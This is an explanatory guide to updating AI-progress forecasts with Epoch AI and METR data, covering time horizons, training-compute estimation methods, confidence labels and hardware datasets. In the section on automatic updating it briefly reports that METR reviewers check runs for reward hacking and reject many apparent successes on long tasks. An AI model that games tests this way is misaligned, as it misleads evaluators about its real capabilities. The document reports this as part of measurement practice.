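# Using public compute and capability data to update AI forecasts

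## What a forecasting model takes from outside data

A forecasting model of AI progress is a set of equations that turns measurements of past AI systems into dated predictions about future ones. A forecaster might use one to estimate when AI systems could do a month of a programmer's work unaided, or when they could take over AI research. Most forecasters rely on measurements published by a few organisations, chiefly Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public datasets on AI models, chips and benchmarks, and METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks. Both organisations keep adding to their data and sometimes correct it, so forecasts based on it go out of date.

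### Basic terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Developers also find better methods, which let later models reach the same performance with fewer operations; this is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor for these better methods. For example, a model trained with 10^26 operations, using methods four times as efficient as those of a reference year, has an effective compute of 4 × 10^26. Nobody can observe the factor of four directly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that "equally capable" means nothing until someone chooses a measure of capability, so every figure for effective compute depends on that choice.

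A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Some forecasters use a combined score from many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Others use an AI agent's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert needs. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. In practice, AI agents are several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

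It helps to separate a forecasting model's structure, parameters and input data. The structure is the equations, such as one in which time horizons double at a steady rate. The parameters are the numbers those equations need, such as the doubling time or the horizon at which AI could replace a team of programmers. The input data are records, such as each AI model's release date, training compute and scores, or a company's computing power and staff in each year. Forecasters estimate some parameters by fitting the equations to the data and choose others by judgement. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of rapid progress, acknowledges in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that only some of its parameter values rest on data and the rest are guesses.

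The same post gives an example in which the three had separate effects. When the group replaced its forecasting model in December 2025, the predicted date for a superhuman coder (an AI as productive as a company of sped-up elite programmers) moved from January 2027 to December 2031, with parameters at their median values. About three of those five years came from changes to the model's structure. The new model gave AI a smaller effect on the pace of AI research, partly because the old code had a bug, and added a term for the computing power that experiments use. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year. Revised parameters added about another year, 0.6 of it because measured 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the group expected. Someone who saw only the two dates might have attributed the whole five-year shift to new evidence about AI.

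### The simplest dated forecast

If a quantity doubles at a constant rate, the time until it reaches some target is

time to target = doubling time × log2(target ÷ present value)

where log2 gives the number of doublings that separate the two values. Suppose, to invent an example, that the best AI system has a time horizon of 5 hours, that horizons double every 6 months, and that the forecaster cares about tasks of 160 hours, roughly a month of work. The target is 32 times the present value, which makes five doublings and a wait of 30 months.

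The example also shows how errors in the inputs change the forecast. If the true present value is 2.5 hours, the system needs one more doubling and the forecast date moves six months later. If the doubling time is 4 months, the wait falls to 20 months. If the forecaster assumes the relevant task takes 1,600 hours, the system needs 8.3 doublings and the wait grows to 50 months. The largest change comes from this assumption about the task, which the forecaster doesn't take from any dataset.

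Published forecasts use much the same arithmetic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, reported a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) and a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Going from there to the paper's target of a month of work (167 hours) takes 6.5 doublings, which the formula puts near the end of 2028. The paper's own range was mid-2028 to mid-2031. Starting from o3 gives a date towards the early end of that range because o3 lay above the long-run trend line. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether "present value" means the newest model's horizon or the value of the fitted line on the same date.

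The formula works for any steady exponential. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* applies it to the revenue of the leading AI companies. Growing 4.1-fold a year, revenue of about $20 billion would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The paper acknowledges there is something silly about this extrapolation, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off.

Levelling off is one of several ways the constant rate can fail. Growth in chips, money or staff may slow. AI systems may speed up the research that produces their successors. Even without this speed-up, time horizons may grow faster than exponentially, because if AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, the horizon must go to infinity at some finite date. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, tested how much the shape of the trend matters in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.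 He got three median dates for full automation of coding, all compatible with the same table of measurements: 2029 with faster-than-exponential growth, 2034 with an exponential trend and his other parameters unchanged, and 2030 with an exponential trend and the more recent doubling time of about four months.

### Compute requirements and capability trends

Older models defined their target as an amount of computation. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs and projected when machines would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can) would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report instead estimated how much compute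 it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, and when developers would have that much, allowing for algorithmic progress. Her target was AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. AI Futures gives her median as 2050, while Epoch AI's review of timeline models gives 2052.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE kept Cotra's method of setting the compute requirement and added a feedback loop. Both divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of them than to do 20% of them. The share of tasks that AI performs and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers determine the research effort. A growth equation converts that effort into gains in software efficiency. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, and more effective compute raises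 the share of tasks that AI performs. Such a model needs outside data on training compute, its growth rate and the pace of algorithmic progress.

Davidson's model, with his original settings, predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to AI Futures, the same model with newer figures gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so updating the inputs alone moved the date about a decade earlier. GATE, with its median parameters, gives 2034.

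Trend-based models take the target from measured performance. METR's extrapolation is the simplest, needing only a horizon, a doubling time and a target. The AI Futures Model is a hybrid. It extends METR's horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would require, then projects effective compute from data on computing power and research labour. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would give up all its human programmers to keep. In August 2026 the model's developers added two other ways to estimate the compute requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. The speed-up figures come largely from staff surveys and the forecasters' own judgement.

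There is still disagreement about whether a benchmark trend is the right one to extend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real research work is messier than benchmark tasks and that AI can manage only much shorter stretches of it. He finds that, at 80% reliability, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. Kwa and colleagues looked for such a gap in 2025 and found that models did worse on their messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. They did not rule out slower progress on software engineers' everyday work. If Naam is right, a forecaster who keeps the METR series fully up to date could still be predicting when AI will complete long benchmark tasks, rather than when it will do comparable research work.

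### A new row, a corrected row, a changed instrument

METR's time-horizon data changed for three different reasons between January and April 2026. A program would detect all three kinds of change in the same way, as a file that differs from the last download.

METR added Gemini 3.1 Pro to its time-horizon data on 15 April, according to the update log on its time-horizon page. The older measurements are unchanged, and the forecaster refits the trend with one more data point.

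On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected existing values. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, reports that the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.0, although the model itself had not changed. With the doubling time of 129 days that Metavert cites, a forecast starting from that value would shift about five weeks later. Forecasts made before the correction used the wrong value, and nobody can reconstruct them unless someone kept the data vintage, which is the table exactly as it stood on the day of the forecast.

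In January 2026 METR replaced its time-horizon measure with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which uses a larger set of tasks and new software for running them. The same model can therefore have different horizons under the two versions without any change in its capabilities. METR (2026) kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the new ones. The joined series had the same doubling time as the old series, 196 days, with a slightly poorer fit to a straight line. That was reassuring for the long trend, but METR could establish it only by comparing the two versions. Another change of measure may be near. METR now marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the full title of its latest capabilities survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities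 as harder to measure.

Forecasters often respond to several of these events at once. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) switched to TH1.1, added newly tested models, revised the group's own parameter estimates, and then gave a single new date. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR, so a METR correction can also reach a forecaster through Epoch, and agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Epoch's page describes the measure as the longest task a model can complete, whereas METR's 50% figure is the task length at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

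### Automatic and reviewed updating

In full automation, a program downloads the latest files, refits the parameters and publishes a new date before anyone looks at the result. A reviewed refit adds a person who examines what changed and can hold the forecast back.

Even full automation would depend on slow human work upstream. To measure one AI model, METR runs it six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Several people then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an AI gets the score by exploiting a flaw in the test. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. The checks matter most for the long tasks that drive current forecasts. Metavert cites a METR finding that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR also does not promise to test every notable model. In early September 2026, the newest entry in its log was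 dated 8 May, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no time horizon. A program that treated the unchanged file as a lack of progress would have been badly wrong.

Few public tools, and perhaps none, seem to refit a forecast of AI progress as new data arrive. The closest is the *Autonomy frontier tracker*, a website with a weekly view of METR's data and a calculator that estimates the months until AI reaches horizons of an hour, eight hours or a day. The calculator assumes a constant doubling rate, and the site's description doesn't mention refitting that rate to new measurements. The site also uses two METR files that may not match, because a new model can appear in the headline summary before its individual runs appear in the other file.

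ForecastBench is more fully automated. According to Epoch AI, it runs every night, collects questions from prediction markets and public databases, records outcomes and scores the forecasts. But it tests how well AI models forecast events in general and does not predict the course of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. It lists continuous, real-time insight into model capabilities among the things the field still lacks, and recommends monitoring at a frequency closer to that of quantitative finance than to that of traditional technology forecasting.

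The AI Futures Model has an interactive website, but its forecasters revise it by hand. The online post *We need Git for AI Timelines* complains that this is too slow. It points out that five days after the first-quarter update of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which arguably made some of the new parameters outdated. It proposes a shared repository in which each forecaster records every change of mind with a reason, as programmers do with code. A member of the project replied that the group bundles small changes into quarterly updates and could post them as they arise, but was wary of the extra effort. The proposal would make reviewed updates faster and easier to trace, though a person would still make each change.

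Updating a model by hand can also leave some of its inputs out of date. The August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues introduced the new methods based on programmer speed-up and revenue. In it, Brendan Halstead noted that the model's input time series were somewhat rough and had not changed since December, although he now expected more spending on AI infrastructure than he had then. A scheduled download could have flagged the stale figures, but it would have helped little with the next revision. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts for a fully automated AI researcher to 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026), after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate was a judgement about one company, and someone had to read it and decide what it meant for the model.

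## Reading the data on training compute

Epoch AI maintains a database of AI models from 1950 to the present, which it describes as the largest public one of its kind. Each row is a model, and the columns give its release date, developer, size, training data, hardware and training compute, with notes on where the figures came from. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to these columns, counted 3,731 models in late November 2026. Only 1,429 (38%) had a figure for training compute. More had a figure for parameters (64%), the values a model learns in training, and far fewer had one for the cost of training (6%).

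### Which models the database includes

A model qualifies if it is reliably documented, has a component that learns, and has actually been trained. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets a higher bar for models marked as notable, of which there were 1,128 in November. A notable model needs at least one of the following: more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark, historical importance, or a training cost above both $1 million in 2023 prices and 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. Staff can also add models at their discretion. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, so the cost threshold is now about $4.9 million. A $2 million model could have qualified on cost some years ago but would not today.

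The notable subset also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, citation counts refresh every month, so a paper from 2023 can become notable in 2026. The newest models have had no time to collect citations, so they must qualify some other way. The filter can also favour some countries. When Epoch AI studied compute trends in China, it used the full database because Chinese models had been less likely to count as notable.

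The written definitions are sometimes inconsistent. The documentation sets the citation threshold at 5,000, while Epoch AI's main data page sets it at 1,000. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute at release, but *Records* uses the top five. Anyone who rebuilds these subsets from the descriptions may get different rows from those in the published files. Filtering on the database's own columns is safer.

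Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Staff often enter the compute estimate later than the rest of the row. The latest few months of data therefore look emptier than they eventually will, and a blank compute cell in a new row doesn't mean the training run was small.

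Epoch updates the downloadable CSV file daily. Besides the full database, it offers separate files for notable, frontier and large-scale models. Large-scale models are those trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. Anyone can reuse the data with credit under the Creative Commons Attribution licence.

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* also charts Epoch's figures, coloured by whether the developer reported them or Epoch estimated them. The few models with no recorded method count as estimated. In early December 2026 the page showed "Last updated March 12, 2025" next to "Retrieved on November 26, 2026", so a program that checked only the first date would have treated the data as 20 months old. *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) provides an older series from Epoch's database.

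DataHub's *API Access* describes another copy, from March 2026. Its column list is useful because it includes fields missing from *Records*, such as lower and upper bounds on training compute and the date each row last changed. It also gives the row count as about 21,600, six times Epoch's count, probably because someone counted lines of text, and abstracts and notes can run over several lines.

An error in Epoch's database carries over into both copies, so an independent check has to come from developers' own reports or from a fresh calculation.

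### How Epoch estimates compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* says that if a developer publishes its training compute, the figure goes straight into the database. Otherwise, staff use one of three main methods, depending on what the developer has disclosed.

**Hardware.** The calculation multiplies the time that chips spent on training by the speed at which they worked:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

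Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. Memory and network delays usually hold it to 30–50% in large runs. For example, OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took about 2,500 V100-days, which is the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. Epoch assumed that the chips used 16-bit numbers, which gives a peak of 125 × 10^12 operations a second, and ran at 30% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is

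2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

With 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. An unknown number format can matter more than utilisation. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports that one V100 GPU ran for a week but doesn't give the number format, and Epoch reckons that this alone could change the estimate fourfold.

**Counting operations.** For most language models, there is a simple rule:

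training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. If the developer goes through the data several times, each pass counts. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count.

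The rule can overestimate training compute for small models. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, described a 213-million-parameter model trained on about 7.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while Epoch's layer-by-layer count is 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that convert words to numbers, which the model looks up with little arithmetic.

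Epoch prefers counting to the hardware method when it can do both, because the hardware method usually requires assuming a utilisation. Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2-70B for both. With 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, counting gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. With 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s and 40% utilisation, the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23, about 8% lower. The database appears to use 8.1 × 10^23, roughly halfway between the two. Epoch also lists a utilisation of 0.4192 for this model, which equals 8.1 × 10^23 divided by the chips' peak output over the same hours. The utilisation figure therefore seems to come from the compute estimate, so a forecaster can't use it to check that estimate.

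**Benchmark scores.** When a developer discloses too little for either calculation, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks.

Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark performance assumes that it turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models whose compute is known. Algorithmic progress breaks this assumption, so the method will overstate the compute used by a later, more efficient model. Epoch therefore compared new models only with those at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out too late for the comparison, or for reasoning models such as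 OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute while answering. Forecasters studying how capability depends on compute should leave these estimates out, since the estimates already assume such a relationship. The database has a column for the estimation method, so these estimates are easy to filter out.

Some estimates need more judgement. Epoch estimated the compute for Mistral Large by dividing a known training cost by a cloud provider's prices. Inflection AI said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 10^25 FLOP for its previous model, and the new one performed better, so Epoch entered 10^25 instead.

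### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch gives most rows a confidence label. The labels describe 90% intervals, so about one value in ten should fall outside its interval. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates this definition to June 2024. On its main data page, Epoch says more loosely that Confident records "are accurate within a factor of 3x", which could mislead a reader into treating the interval as a guarantee.

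A forecasting model usually needs a standard deviation instead. Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. A 90% interval then reaches 1.645 standard deviations either side of the estimate, and

standard deviation in orders of magnitude = log10(factor) ÷ 1.645

| Label | 90% interval | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x | 0.29 | Technical details from a reliable source |
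| Likely | within 10x | 0.61 | Similar methods with weaker inputs, such as a detailed leak |
| Speculative | within about 31x | 0.91 | A best guess, for instance from models of similar ability |

The last column follows the descriptions that Our World in Data reproduces. A Speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP has a 90% interval from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, which spans several years of growth in frontier training compute.

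Each row has one confidence label for three quantities (training compute, parameters and dataset size), and the label reflects whichever is most uncertain. It can therefore understate confidence in the compute figure, but it shouldn't overstate it. Suppose a developer reports its training compute exactly but says only that it used "trillions" of tokens. The row might be labeled Speculative because of the dataset size, and a program that applied 0.91 to the compute would give a precisely known figure almost no weight. *Records* notes that compute is typically the most uncertain of the three, so the label will often be right for it. But the confidence column has entries for 3,535 models and only 1,429 have compute figures, so most entries can't be about compute.

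For the few models that most affect a frontier forecast, it's worth reading the notes on each estimate and setting the uncertainty by hand. The lower and upper bounds that DataHub lists as columns would be better still, where Epoch has filled them in. Epoch also sometimes publishes intervals for compute alone. Its work on OpenAI's spending gave GPT-4o a 10th to 90th percentile range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, much narrower than a Likely label would imply.

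### How accurate the estimates are

The clearest accuracy test is Epoch AI's test of its benchmark method. Epoch left out models whose compute it knew, estimated their compute from the other models, and compared the estimates with the known values. The last three rows come from a test that left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
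|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1x too low |
| Llama 3, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2x too high |
| Llama 3, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2x too high |

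When estimating compute from test scores, the method had an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The root-mean-square error is about 0.36 orders of magnitude, which would put the method between Confident and Likely. But the test covers only six different models, all with openly available weights. Epoch needs the method for closed models, whose efficiency it doesn't know, so the errors there could be larger.

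The estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, suggest that training compute figures can be off by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives it 6.4 × 10^25, apparently estimated from benchmark scores. Epoch's later article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) includes an illustrative calculation in which OpenAI spends about $200 million on pre-training the model. A note in the article puts the expected training cost slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4. Epoch's figures for Grok 4 work out at about 10^18 FLOP per dollar. At that price, GPT-4.5 would have used between 2 × 10^26 and nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or three to eight times the figure in the list. All these numbers are estimates, and the two companies may have paid different prices per operation, so the comparison can't settle which figure is right.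 If the cost-based range is right, a forecaster who treated the list's figure as accurate within 3x would have allowed too little room for error.

A proper test of the labels would use estimates that Epoch published before the developer disclosed the true figure or better evidence appeared. The cross-validation doesn't meet this standard, because Epoch already knew the answers and tested only one method. The changelog doesn't provide such a test either, because its three entries describe changes to the documentation and table layout, not corrections to individual models.

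The test would also need many cases. If seven out of seven estimates fell within their stated intervals, the true coverage could still be as low as 65% (at 95% confidence). Showing that coverage was at least 90% would take about 29 out of 29, and each label would need its own set of cases. There are too few comparisons above to confirm or refute Epoch's 90% claim. Someone who saves the daily file could collect more before-and-after pairs over time.

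### Missing data at the frontier

In September 2026, Epoch AI's online summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In the same summary, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. If that trend had continued for the 14 months after Grok 4's release, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

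The gap may exist because developers stopped making their final runs so much bigger, or because they carried on without disclosing enough for Epoch to make an estimate. A forecaster with only this data can't tell which explanation is true. A program that treated Grok 4 as the current maximum would show a sudden halt in growth.

The summary may also lag behind the database, since it mentions only "3,200+" models. A maintainer should sort the latest CSV by training compute before concluding that it contains nothing larger. Still, in early December 2026, none of the ten newest items on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page estimated the training compute of a 2026 model. Most were about chips, data centres and spending, and one tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

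Missing values were already common in 2025. Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 10^25 FLOP. Eight of these, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no compute estimate. Epoch was fairly sure that they were above the threshold because of their performance and their developers' resources, but could not say by how much. Forecasters whose statistical models can handle lower bounds should keep these entries as "at least 10^25 FLOP", because deleting them would remove some of the most capable AI models of the period.

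Even the figure for Grok 4, which has the highest training compute on record, is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips by scaling up from what it knew about Grok 3, using public statements by xAI that it calls "often vague". An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so that many chip-hours could produce at most 9 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach the estimated 5 × 10^26, the chips would have needed a utilisation of about 56%, a little above the usual 30–50%. Utilisation in that usual range, with 16-bit numbers throughout, would give a total of 2.7 to 4.4 × 10^26. Faster 8-bit arithmetic in part of the run could explain the difference. Epoch also calculated the cost in two ways and got $490 million both times, but both calculations rest on the same estimate of the run, so their agreement is little evidence that the estimate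 is right.

### What final-run compute leaves out

Training compute in Epoch AI's database means the compute used in the run that produced the released model. For years this was a fair guide to how much effort had gone into a model. OpenAI increased it about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the pattern implied about 2 × 10^27 for GPT-5. But when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Epoch concluded that it had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

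Epoch attributes this to a change in how OpenAI trained its models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then refines it, and for reasoning models this includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the approaches that work are reinforced. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques then made post-training far more productive, and Epoch estimates that they let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

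In Epoch's illustration, a developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now manage with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate because the data is limited and the figure depends on the benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it didn't because this would have taken more time, experiments and post-training data than OpenAI had, with competitors close behind.

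The drop in training compute would mislead a forecaster who used it to measure OpenAI's overall effort. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the 2024 total, or 10%, paid for the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and other development work. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer, reports that other leading companies were also putting a lot of compute into experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a large run. Adding up final runs therefore doesn't measure the compute available for AI research, which is an input to forecasting models such as the takeoff models.

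Reinforcement learning is part of training and belongs in the total, but counting operations from the pre-training tokens leaves it out. It is also hard to measure, because the model generates large amounts of text during this stage and the developer may not say how much. The omission hardly mattered when post-training was 1% of the total. Epoch cites one estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training within eight months, and a total that left it out would then be half the true figure. Epoch did not expect such growth to last much more than a year.

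The database's definitions add to the difficulty. *Records* defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, a form of post-training, but *Estimation* says fine-tuning compute goes in its own column. A forecaster may therefore count some fine-tuning compute twice by adding that column to the training compute column, or miss some by leaving it out. Epoch also leaves open whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated training data for it.

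The training compute figure excludes inference, the computation a model does each time someone uses it. A reasoning model can get better answers by working for longer, so two models with the same training compute may score very differently if one uses more compute per question.

A forecaster should choose between extending the trend in the largest training run and the trend in the compute behind the best model, because the two would have given very different forecasts after GPT-4. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known run rose about 24-fold. But Epoch notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as it did. Epoch expected the two trends to move closer again, with GPT-6 probably using more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be so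 large a share of the total that it couldn't keep growing as fast without substantially raising total compute.

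## Reading the data on chips, data centres and spending

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use to train their largest models, but the chips, buildings and electricity they need are harder to hide. Forecasters can use hardware data to estimate an upper limit on the next training run and how fast that limit is growing, and to partly make up for missing training compute figures. Hardware data also covers the compute used for experiments, which records of final training runs leave out.

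Most of the public data again comes from Epoch AI. Epoch usually measures the capacity of a group of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. It compares speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most frontier training runs now use, so one H100e is 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second. Epoch's overview page, *AI chips*, gives recent update dates for some of the datasets below.

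| Dataset | What Epoch observes | What it infers | Latest data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning hardware | Makers' specifications, some prices | Prices of chips that makers keep for themselves | 19 November 2026 | Over 180 types of AI chip |
| GPU clusters | Announcements, papers, lists of supercomputers | Missing speeds, power and costs | Retired | 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025 |
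| AI data centres | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Power, chips and cost | December 2026 | 46% of world capacity (90% interval 30–79%) |
| AI chip sales | Makers' revenue, analysts' counts | Number of each chip sold | 24 November 2026 | Five chip designers |
| AI chip owners | Nvidia's statements about its customers, company accounts | Each buyer's share | Quarterly, to the end of 2025 | The same five designers |
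| AI chip users | Stated power capacity, reported cloud spending | Capacity each developer uses | Year-end figures for 2023–2025 | Five AI developers |

Epoch AI refreshes the chip-sales file daily, but chip makers report revenue once a quarter, so a recent date on the file doesn't guarantee new evidence. The release of a new chip adds a further delay. In autumn 2026, Epoch noted that Nvidia had begun shipping its Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them in the quarter ending in July.

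### How fast the largest systems have grown

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) built the GPU clusters dataset. They searched news reports, company announcements and existing lists for systems on a single campus that were at least 1% as fast as the largest system at the time. This gave 825 entries, of which they removed 355, including planned systems, probable duplicates and systems that were too small. They then fitted trends to the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started operating, between January 2019 and March 2025.

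| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5x | 2.4–2.7x |
| Number of chips | 1.6x | 1.5–1.8x |
| Speed per chip | 1.6x | 1.5–1.7x |
| Power needed | 2.0x | 1.6–2.2x |
| Speed per watt | 1.34x | 1.25–1.43x |
| Hardware cost | 1.9x | 1.8–2.1x |

The speed of the largest AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months, and their power demand doubled about every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW. If the trends continued, the largest in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. Pilz and colleagues thought power was the most likely obstacle to this growth.

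The intervals in the table describe the scatter among known systems and don't account for missing ones. The dataset covered 20–37% of H100s, under 4% of Google's own chips, 43% of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Its coverage of leading systems was better, including about half of those used for the 25 largest training runs, so its growth rates for leading systems are more reliable than any total calculated from the same data.

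Epoch AI reports faster growth in its newer data-centre work. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. The two measures differ because Epoch follows the record holder instead of the top ten, covers a later period and uses 8-bit speeds. When Pilz and colleagues looked only at company-owned systems and took each chip's fastest number format, they got 3.0x a year, which accounts for much of the gap.

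The number format can also change comparisons between countries. The total capacity Pilz and colleagues found in the United States is 7.7 times the Chinese total in H100e but only 4.8 times in operations per second, probably because more of the Chinese systems use chips without fast 8-bit arithmetic. They put the American share of world capacity at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Epoch's newer dataset on chip imports, which uses customs records, puts the shares since 2022 at 72% and about 10%. The agreement on the American share is reassuring because the methods are so different.

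Epoch AI has since retired the GPU clusters dataset and directs users to its data-centre dataset. The old file is still useful for the years before 2024, but its power estimates are not directly comparable with the paper's. The paper multiplied chip power by 2.03 to allow for other equipment, while Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) uses 1.82, which lowers the estimates by about 10% for the same systems.

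### Estimating power from satellite images

The newer dataset mostly covers American data centres that opened in 2024 or later, including expansions still under construction. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner and are near each other, usually within 10 km.

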